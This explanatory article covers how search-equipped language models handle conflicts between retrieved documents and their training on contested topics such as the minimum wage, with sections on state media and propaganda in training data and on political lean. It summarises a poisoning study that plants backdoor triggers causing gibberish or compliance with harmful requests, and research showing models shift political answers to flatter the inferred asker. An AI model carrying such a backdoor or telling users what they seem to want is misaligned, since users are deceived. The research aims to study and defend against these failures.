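# When retrieved evidence contradicts a language model's training on contested topics

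## How a model with a search tool answers a contested question

A large language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Training on an enormous body of writing leaves a compressed and imperfect record of that writing in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Without any documents in its input, the model answers from its parameters alone, and the answer or leaning it then gives is its *trained prior*.

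Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can also search the web before they answer. The text they fetch goes into the model's *context*, which is everything the model is given when it answers: the user's question, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any retrieved documents. Fetching relevant documents and having a model answer with them in its context is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Much of its appeal is that a store of documents can change every day, while updating a model's parameters takes a lot of computation. But the retrieved documents may contradict the information in the parameters. This problem is greatest on a *contested question*, one on which public positions differ, because the training text and the retrieved documents may each favour a side.

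### From the question to a cited answer

According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. If a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, for example, it might first search for "minimum wage employment effects" and then for "California fast food minimum wage study".

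The queries go to an *index*, the searchable store of documents the system retrieves from. An index can be a company's private files or something close to the open web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT uses third-party search providers and material supplied directly by partner publishers, including Reuters, Le Monde and News Corp.

A *retriever* then picks and ranks documents from the index. Older retrievers count the words a document shares with the query. Many newer ones use an *embedder*, a small model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The retriever returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. Because this method measures resemblance, a careless article about the minimum wage can match the query as closely as a careful one, so web search engines add other signals. OpenAI tells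 site owners only that it ranks by "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant and reliable information.

The model receives few of the ranked documents, and often only parts of those. A search usually returns titles and short snippets, and the system then opens some of the pages. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) took up to ten Google results for each query, split every page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the windows that best matched the query. They used text from the pages because snippets can mislead. For a query about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

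For the minimum-wage question, the context might now hold two economics papers on a California law that raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years employment in the state's limited-service restaurants was about 3.5 percent lower than it would have been without the law. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, finds that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent and reports the effect on jobs as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in wages. The elasticity is −0.19 with one common method and −0.04 with another that reweights the comparison states to match California's earlier path. For a 7 percent wage rise, these elasticities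 imply job losses of about 1.3 and 0.3 percent.

Finally, the model writes its response. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this step as *p(y | q, c; θ)*, the probability of a response *y* given the question *q*, the context *c* and the parameters *θ*. In this basic design, the retrieved documents (*c*) and the model's training (*θ*) enter a single calculation, and no separate step works out an answer from each and compares the two. The model also attaches citations, which OpenAI warns can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. A link beside a sentence identifies a page that ought to support it, but doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page rather than from the parameters.

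### Where slant can enter

A model's answer can be slanted before it searches. If the training data contain more text from one side of the minimum-wage debate, the model may lean that way. Governments can also affect the balance when their state media fill the web. Developers then tune the model with examples of good answers, human ratings and written rules, which can reduce a slant or introduce one. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which covers, for instance, how its models should handle topics with several perspectives.

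The wording of a query can affect which articles a model finds. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of queries on the same news story, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. One pair concerns a report by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's budget analysts, on a federal minimum wage of $10.10. The left-leaning query asks whether the increase is a fair way to reduce inequality and lift nearly a million people out of poverty. The right-leaning one asks whether it distributes job losses unfairly, eliminating about 500,000 opportunities for workers. Both draw on the same report, but a retriever that ranks articles by their similarity to the query may put different ones first. ChatGPT may also draw on saved memories of earlier conversations when it rewrites a user's query, so what the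 user once told it can affect what it finds.

A search can return only documents in the search engine's index. The index may hold many articles from prolific publishers and few from behind paywalls, and someone may have planted documents in it to change answers. Ranking then determines which of the available documents the model sees. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) notes in its review of work on web search that search engines tend to favour pages that are already popular, which can narrow the range of views even for a neutrally phrased query.

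Even with a well-chosen set of documents, the model must still select which findings to report and how to word them. The Congressional Budget Office's 2019 report *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* gives a median estimate that a $15 federal minimum wage would put 1.3 million people out of work, and about a two-thirds chance that the true change lies between roughly zero and a loss of 3.7 million. An answer could accurately cite only the median, only the possibility of almost no loss, or only the loss of 3.7 million, and each choice would leave a different impression.

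A slanted final answer does not show which stage caused the slant. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, therefore log the model's queries, the documents each search returns, the documents the model opens and its answer. They can then tell whether the search never returned the contrary evidence, the model did not open it, or the model opened it and still answered wrongly.

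### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts conflicts by where the two sides come from. In a *context-memory conflict*, a document in the context contradicts the model's "memory", meaning what its parameters hold from training. This happens, for example, when a model that answers "no effect on jobs" without documents is then given the paper by Clemens and colleagues.

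Documents can also contradict each other, as the two California papers do. Researchers call this an inter-context conflict. Cattan and colleagues classify these conflicts by the response each one calls for. If some sources are out of date, the model should use the newest. If a source is false, the model should disregard it. If the sources express differing opinions or research findings, the model should set out the debate neutrally. If the sources only appear to disagree, the model should combine them, since a study of one state's restaurants and a national forecast can both be right. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides these conflicts more finely, into six types, including differences in perspective and in level of detail.

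The remaining possibility is that the model's memory conflicts with itself. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes this intra-memory conflict as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data disagreed. For example, a model might answer "Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?" differently from "Do minimum-wage rises kill jobs?" This complicates the study of the other conflicts, because a trained prior is sometimes a spread of answers that depends on how the researcher phrases the question.

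In a context-memory conflict, a model is sometimes right to follow the document, because the facts may have changed since its training ended. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs a document to answer correctly. A model trained before April 2024 has no data on the effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage. What the model learned may also be slanted, in which case a document from the neglected side improves the answer.

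At other times the document is the worse source. It may be false, whether by mistake or on purpose, or it may be true but incomplete, like an article that reports CBO's 3.7 million and leaves out the rest of the range. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omission, since every sentence in the article could be true.

When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the contradiction alone is not enough to determine whether the passage is a correction or a fabrication, since either can be fluently written. Dates, the identity of the source and agreement with other documents help somewhat, but there is no settled rule for using them. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, lists the question of when context should override memory as a gap in current research.

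### Disputed facts and matters of judgement

Whether California's law reduced fast-food employment is a factual question. Economists disagree about it because they choose different data and comparison states, and more evidence could narrow the gap. Whether a state should raise its minimum wage also depends on values. Two people who accept the same estimates can still disagree because they weigh higher pay for workers who keep their jobs differently against the losses of those who don't. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) states that any question that depends even partly on contested values has no single objective answer.

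The Model Spec makes a similar distinction. It directs the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and to give relevant context without taking a stance on most moral questions. The two are not always easy to separate. "Is the minimum wage good for poor families?" combines a factual question about incomes with a judgement about what counts as good. Cattan and colleagues put opinions and contradictory research findings in one category because a neutral summary suits both. That category is sensible for writing answers but too coarse for testing a model, because only disputes over research findings have a correct answer that could eventually be used to mark the model's response.

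### Measuring which source prevails

For disputed facts, the simplest measure is the *context-following rate*, the share of conflicts in which the model gives the document's answer. Fouilhé and colleagues use a common design in which they tell the model something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then ask for the capital and record whether the model favours "London" or "Warsaw". One version of the test searches the first few words of the reply for either name, and another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two. The researchers also ask the question without the false statement, because there is no conflict to measure if the model never knew the capital. Xu and colleagues note that models differ in what they know, so test questions that create conflicts for one model may create none for another.

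A context-following rate carries no verdict on its own. Suppose that every conflict sets one right answer against one wrong one, and that the model always gives one of the two. Let *p* be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, *f*₁ the context-following rate in those cases, and *f*₀ the rate in the cases where the document is wrong. Then:

accuracy = *p* × *f*₁ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*₀)

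A model that always follows the document has *f*₁ = *f*₀ = 1, so its accuracy equals *p*. It scores 90 percent with an index whose documents are right in nine out of ten conflicts, and 20 percent with one whose documents are right in two out of ten. A discerning model would have a high *f*₁ and a low *f*₀, meaning that it would usually follow the document when the document is right and rarely when it is wrong. Ye and colleagues track nearly these two quantities, which they call knowledge-gap recovery, where good context supplies what the model lacked, and misleading-context override, where bad context replaces a correct answer.

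Researchers can't score accuracy on a matter of judgement, so they measure *stance shift*, the change in how often a model takes one side when documents are added to its context. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) ask a model how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses, and offer it two statements. One is that an increase will improve the living standards of low-income workers, and the other is that it will lead to job losses and hinder small businesses. They randomise the order of the options and record the model's choice with and without a retrieved document. If a model chose the job-loss statement in 30 trials out of 100 without documents and in 70 with them, the stance shift would be 40 percentage points.

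Kim and colleagues score lean from −1 (wholly liberal) to +1 (wholly conservative), and they model the way slants combine with a short equation:

*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + *ε*

*L* is the model's lean without documents, *E* is the lean of the top-ranked documents, *R* is the lean of the whole system's answers, and *ε* is a remainder that covers other factors, such as document quality. The sensitivity *s* is how much of a change in the documents' lean passes into the answers, with none passing through when *s* is zero and all of it when *s* is one.

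Forcing a model to choose between two statements makes its answers easy to count, but many issues have more than two positions, and a model that would normally summarise the debate has to pick a side. A shift of zero is also not obviously ideal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that an AI built never to persuade anyone would have to withhold the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Similarly, a model that no document could move would ignore good evidence. A figure for stance shift therefore needs a description of the documents beside it. A shift of forty points may be reasonable learning if the documents were a balanced set of strong studies, but if they were three articles from the same campaign, it is a sign that whoever adds documents to the index can determine the model's answer.

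## How training gives a model a slant before it searches

A model's lean without documents, the *L* in Kim and colleagues' equation, forms in two stages. In *pretraining*, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, largely web pages, and adjusts its parameters to make the real text more probable. This produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer tunes the base model with example answers and ratings, using far less text.

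Pretraining fits a model to its training text whether or not that text is true. If most pages about a parliament describe it in the same admiring phrases, learning those phrases improves the model's predictions. The trained prior on a contested question therefore depends partly on who publishes the most about it and whose pages are open to crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web.

### State media in the training data

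In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this route in six studies, five of them about China. They argue that a government can affect models it doesn't regulate, because state outlets publish a lot of text, repeat the same wording and are often free to read, while censorship removes opposing views.

The first study examined CulturaX, an open training set drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. The researchers compared its roughly 189 million Chinese documents with some 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had attributed to government scripts, and with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They counted a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences that human readers usually suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched.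 Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would still have left most of the material in the training set.

The paper compares the 1.64 percent of documents that contain state phrasing with the 0.04 percent that come from Chinese Wikipedia, a ratio of about 41 to 1. The comparison is uneven because it counts state phrasing anywhere on the web but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's site. When the researchers identified both by their wording, the ratio was 12 to 1.

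Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the output of GPT and Claude models. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of the Chinese web, and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models produced a near copy of the remaining words for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of the general Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state-coordinated text. Like the first study, this one is descriptive and can't show that exposure to the text changed any answer.

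Only the third study changed the training data. It continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, with up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received state-scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third received general web text. All three were then tuned on the same English instructions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model that had only the instruction tuning. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was judged more pro-government nearly 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more pro-government, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles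 answered that China is a democratic country.

This is causal evidence that such articles can produce a pro-government lean. The figure of 6,400 doesn't carry over to commercial models, though, because the articles came at the very end of Llama 2's pretraining, when new text probably affects a model most. The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

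Outsiders can't change a commercial model's training, but they can change the language of the prompt, and a model tends to draw most on training text in that language. In the fourth study, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for prompts about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other prompts. With a language model as judge, the figures for prompts about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party.

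These two studies are also experiments, and they establish that asking in Chinese makes the answer more favourable to China's government. They don't establish that state media are the reason, because Chinese-language writing could be more favourable to China even without state media. The gap between scripted news and general web text in the Llama experiment is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, at least for Llama. Whatever the cause, the same retrieved article about China's political system could contradict a model's trained prior when the user asks in English and agree with it when the user asks in Chinese.

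The sixth study is correlational and covers 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language, so local media probably supply much of the text about local politics. Across four GPT and Claude models, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more, compared with answers in English, in countries with a less free press. Those countries differ in many other ways that could explain the trend. But the trend was specific to questions about the country itself, and it largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

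Most of the commercial models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, describes a replication on the site solomonmg that used current models. The pro-government lean was stronger for countries with less press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries. Newer models completed the state-media phrases far more often than older models did.

All of this could happen without anyone trying to influence chatbots. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, co-author Margaret Roberts cautions that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments run their media with chatbots in mind. A developer's own position may also matter more than the web. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more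 favourable to China on 99 percent of prompts.

### Propaganda within reach of crawlers

Some publishers probably do have chatbots in mind. *LLM grooming* is mass publication meant to get claims into models' training data or search results. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has put out millions of articles. Chatbots have cited its pages after finding them through search. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined the training route. The lab found 37 of the network's English-language articles in the web archive Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a small number, since a single monthly release of the archive holds about two billion pages.

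An article can be in the archive without a model having trained on it, because developers filter and deduplicate crawled text first. To see whether articles survive this filtering, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test couldn't measure Pravda's influence.

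The lab therefore tried older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl had archived many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, without their text, because the text loads through JavaScript, which its crawler doesn't run.

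DFRLab concludes that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for topics on which little else has been written, but the audit doesn't demonstrate it. Even the RT result shows only that a base model memorized articles well enough to finish them from their first sentences. The model may still reject an article's claim when a user asks about it, and the audit doesn't report testing this.

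### What 250 documents can plant

The lab also cites an October 2025 experiment as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model's answers. In that experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so what they planted was much narrower than an opinion.

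With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and to write normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The number of documents needed didn't grow with model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. In further experiments, the trigger made one model switch from English to German and made others comply with harmful requests. More pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. The researchers did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training.

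Training a model to respond to a trigger phrase is easy because no clean document contains the phrase, so nothing else in the training data teaches a different response. To change a model's view on Ukraine or the minimum wage, planted documents must affect its answers however people word the question, and they must compete with everything else in the training data on the subject. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many would change a model's opinion.

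An earlier attack comes closer to giving a model a slant. Wan and colleagues (2023), as described by Souly and colleagues, used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But they put the examples in the instruction-tuning data, which an outsider can't normally reach by publishing web pages.

### The leftward lean on political questions

Outside the case of state media, researchers most often report a slant to the left. According to the review of earlier work in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Rozado (2024) gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most scored left of centre. The review's objection to such tests is that they were designed for people and don't resemble the tasks people use models for.

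Less test-like methods have produced broadly similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes on parliamentary business with real parties' votes. It found that the models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-wing conservative parties.

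The most serious challenge to these measurements is that a model's lean depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested five American models and DeepSeek-R1 on two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. With no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on both quizzes and on the survey questions. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77 percent of the time. That share fell to 14–43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

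Törnberg and Schimmel trace this imbalance to what a model infers about the sender of a bare survey question. When they asked the models to describe the likely sender, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic-leaning answer 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the usual prompt, but not that it is fixed across conversations. The size of the shift should be read with caution, because the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as a request to answer as a conservative Republican.

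The format of the questions also affects the result. Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that a forced-choice quiz score can't separate a preference for liberal policies from default choices that happen to match the quiz's liberal answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) deals with the related problem that some models choose an option by its position, and its design moves those models' scores towards the centre of the scale. Larger tuned models still landed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter, but a score near the centre may mean only that the model's answers had little political content. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that topic, prompt wording and news framing also shift the result.

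Other measures don't always find a left-wing slant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports, then compared the summaries with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. Gemini tended to the right and GPT slightly to the left. Before the 2024 European elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues asked ChatGPT neutral questions about the vote without giving it web access (*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, 2026). ChatGPT named radical-right parties and politicians more often than those of any other group, though a model may mention a party to criticise it rather than support it.

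The claim that American models lean left is most reliable for multiple-choice policy questions from a user who hasn't revealed their politics. It is less reliable when the user has revealed a political identity or asks for an open-ended answer.

### Pretraining or tuning?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of models' political lean in the training sets of three open model families. They used language models to classify samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral. In the main pretraining set of OLMo 3, for instance, 3.8 percent leaned left and 2.2 percent right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining data and by factors of 4.5 and 6.3 in the two tuning sets available for OLMo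 3.

The researchers then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, with the models' responses to statements from European voting-advice quizzes. The average correlation was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions on these issues, which suggests that pretraining sets the direction of the slant. Tuning may then strengthen it, since the example answers used for tuning took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

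This evidence is correlational and covers eight issues, and only OLMo 3 allowed a comparison across training stages. Ceron and colleagues did not retrain a model on rebalanced data to see whether its answers changed. They also don't treat an equal number of left and right documents as the proper target, and counting documents can't show which side's factual claims are better supported.

Tam compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning moderated the model's responses. The base model took sides, though not always the same side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with an argument that access is a right. The tuned version responded to both with a neutral overview. Tam still found a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members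 of Congress, though scores along it varied much less than in the base model. Tam therefore argues that tuning disconnects the partisan material from the output without erasing it, and that a cue about the user's politics might reconnect it.

The two accounts are compatible if tuning teaches a model to present both sides when it can, but leaves it with a consistent choice when it has to pick one. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree, whereas Tam let the model finish a sentence. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so their weaker stances on a quiz may partly reflect muddled answers. In earlier experiments, deliberate tuning made models somewhat less left-leaning, so a developer can adjust the lean after pretraining. Without the base models and the tuning data, outsiders will find it hard to establish how far the makers of closed chatbots have done this.

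## Questions of fact: when a model follows the document and when it keeps its trained answer

Retrieval can correct a slanted or outdated trained prior, and a false document can do harm, only if the model adopts the document's answer. Researchers have mostly measured how often this happens on questions with short, checkable answers, such as who directed a film. These questions are very different from contested topics such as the minimum wage, but they allow an exact count. Even so, the first large experiments seemed to give opposite results.

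### Swapped names and fluent passages

In 2021 a typical question-answering system paired a retriever with a "reader", a fairly small language model tuned on questions and passages. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created conflicts for such readers by swapping names in their passages. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and its passage stated that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. When the researchers changed only "Germany" to "Taiwan", the reader still answered "Germany".

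Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the reader had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often the reader gave the original answer, the substitute answer or something else. A reader tuned on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and kept the original up to 20 percent of the time. A reader tuned on news questions kept the original up to 75 percent of the time. They concluded that these models relied too heavily on memorized answers.

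Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, report that Longpre and colleagues' Natural Questions reader gave the document's substitute answer in 47 percent of cases, kept the original answer in 17 percent, and gave neither in 36 percent. When Longpre and colleagues looked at a sample of the replies that gave neither, nearly half were answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, wrongly cites this work as showing that models ignored the document about 47 percent of the time, when that is how often the reader followed it.

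Much of this literature reports a *memorization ratio*, which leaves those other replies out:

memorization ratio = original ÷ (original + substitute) = 17 ÷ (17 + 47) ≈ 27 percent

A model with a low ratio can still seldom give the document's answer, if most of its replies match neither that answer nor the original one. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is also hard to interpret when the model may never have known the original answer.

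Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the passages incoherent. For example, a sentence about the American capital still mentions the Washington Monument after "London" replaces "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write the opposing passages from scratch. They asked a model a question without documents, recorded its answer and supporting explanation, and then had ChatGPT argue for a different answer of the same type. One such passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions the government's website and the city's royal palace. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after seeing its own explanation, because that answer was already unstable.

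When ChatGPT was given only two passages, both contradicting its own answer, it switched 96 percent of the time on PopQA, a set of trivia questions built from the Wikidata database. Across eight models, the figure ranged from 84 to 98 percent. Some of these switches were corrections. ChatGPT's unaided answers were wrong about as often as they were right, and when its answer was wrong, the opposing passages supported the correct one.

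The two experiments differ in more than the fluency of the passages. Xie and colleagues tested general chat models, told them to answer from the evidence and offered a multiple-choice list, which left little room for a third answer. But when they gave the same models passages with swapped names, the models often kept their trained answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The models and the format stayed the same, so the passages probably account for the difference in results.

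Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, and the probability of the document's answer rose in all 31 models they tested. The median rise was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. The added length may account for part of the rise, since 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells had a similar effect on some models. In other models the unrelated prose lowered the probability, but the fluent passage still raised it.

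### What a reader's training teaches it about documents

Longpre and colleagues also found that readers tuned on passages from worse retrievers gave more memorized answers. This makes sense, because a reader gains little from using passages that often lack the answer. Chen and colleagues tested a reader tuned on 100 passages per question, which contained the answer almost 90 percent of the time. Its memorization ratio was only 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA, another set of questions.

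Jeripity Venkata attributes these low ratios to the volume of evidence. Other results in the same paper suggest that the tuning is responsible instead. When Chen and colleagues gave this reader a single passage at test time, its ratios were 1.5 and 13.3 percent, compared with 14.1 and 34.8 percent for a reader tuned on single passages and tested under the same conditions. Longpre and colleagues also trained away most of the memorized answers by adding passages with swapped names to the tuning data, which reduced the ratio on familiar questions from almost 30 percent to under 3. How readily a model follows documents therefore depends partly on its developer's choices, and a rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

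A reader model can take its answer from a passage without understanding the passage. One of Chen and colleagues' questions asks when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the passage contains the phrase "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East". The researchers edited passages like this so that they no longer supported the answer. The model still gave the original answer 71 percent of the time when they negated every sentence containing that answer, and 84 percent of the time when they changed the verb to "might win". Memory probably doesn't explain this, because the same model dropped the original answer 98 percent of the time when they replaced it with another name throughout the passage. The model seems to have picked out text of the right type, such as a year, and the verb seems to have had little effect. Current models read much better, so the exact rates are out of date.

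Retrieval on contested questions usually returns documents that disagree with each other, and a model's memory has more influence when they do. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it. The reader model then gave the original answer 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent. The researchers infer that the model used its memory to choose between the two answers, though it may also have favored the untouched passages because they were more coherent.

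Xie and colleagues reduced that problem by giving the model a fluent passage for each side. With one passage on each side, 65 percent of GPT-4's definite answers matched its trained answer, compared with only 43 percent for ChatGPT, so not every model favours its trained answer. When two passages contradicted GPT-4's trained answer and one supported it, half of its definite answers still matched it. The order of the two passages mattered a great deal for Llama 2 7B, which kept its trained answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent of the time when it came last.

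### A lone document, a stated answer and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that results in this field conflict because experiments have put models in three different situations. In some, the model is given only a document and a question. In others, the context also includes evidence for the model's own answer. In still others, the instructions specify which source to use. Venkata tested all three situations on five recent models, using 9,970 calls.

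Jeripity Venkata divided 450 questions from PopQA into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. Page views are a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in the training text. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

Every model first answered without the false sentence, then with it placed before the question. In a separate test, the model's answer without the sentence was shown as its own earlier reply in a conversation, followed by a message saying that a new source disagreed, giving the false sentence and repeating the question. For 100 of the items, the instructions were either to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge. The table gives the context-following rates in percent.

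| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The first column is closest to a chatbot that searches before it answers. There, four of the five models nearly always followed a single unsupported sentence. The second column is closer to a user challenging an answer by pasting in an article. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often there, and how well known the subject was made a clear difference. Claude followed it for 95.3 percent of the most obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of the best known, and Llama for 84.6 and 53.8 percent. Gemini's rate barely changed. DeepSeek's rate was low partly because it hedged, giving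 neither answer in about a quarter of its replies.

In the two-turn version (second column), the model had already answered, but it was also told that a new source disagreed. That warning may have caused some of the drop. In another version, a single message told the model "You said" followed by its answer, and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that a model must have given the answer in its own turn before a real conflict arises, but the single-message version also lacked the warning.

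Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, every model followed it in essentially every case. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1 percent of the time and DeepSeek 70.8 percent. This second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the results don't show whether models followed the document less because they were asked for their own knowledge or because they were given a reason to distrust it.

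Jeripity Venkata proposes that the quality of a lone document determines whether a model follows it, and that familiarity with the fact matters mainly when the model's own answer is also under consideration. The first claim rests on the earlier contrast between Longpre's passages and Xie's, because the new experiment did not vary the kind of sentence it used. Llama is an exception to the second, since it followed a lone sentence 94.7 percent of the time for obscure subjects but only 72.0 percent for well-known ones. A few of the sentences it rejected were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

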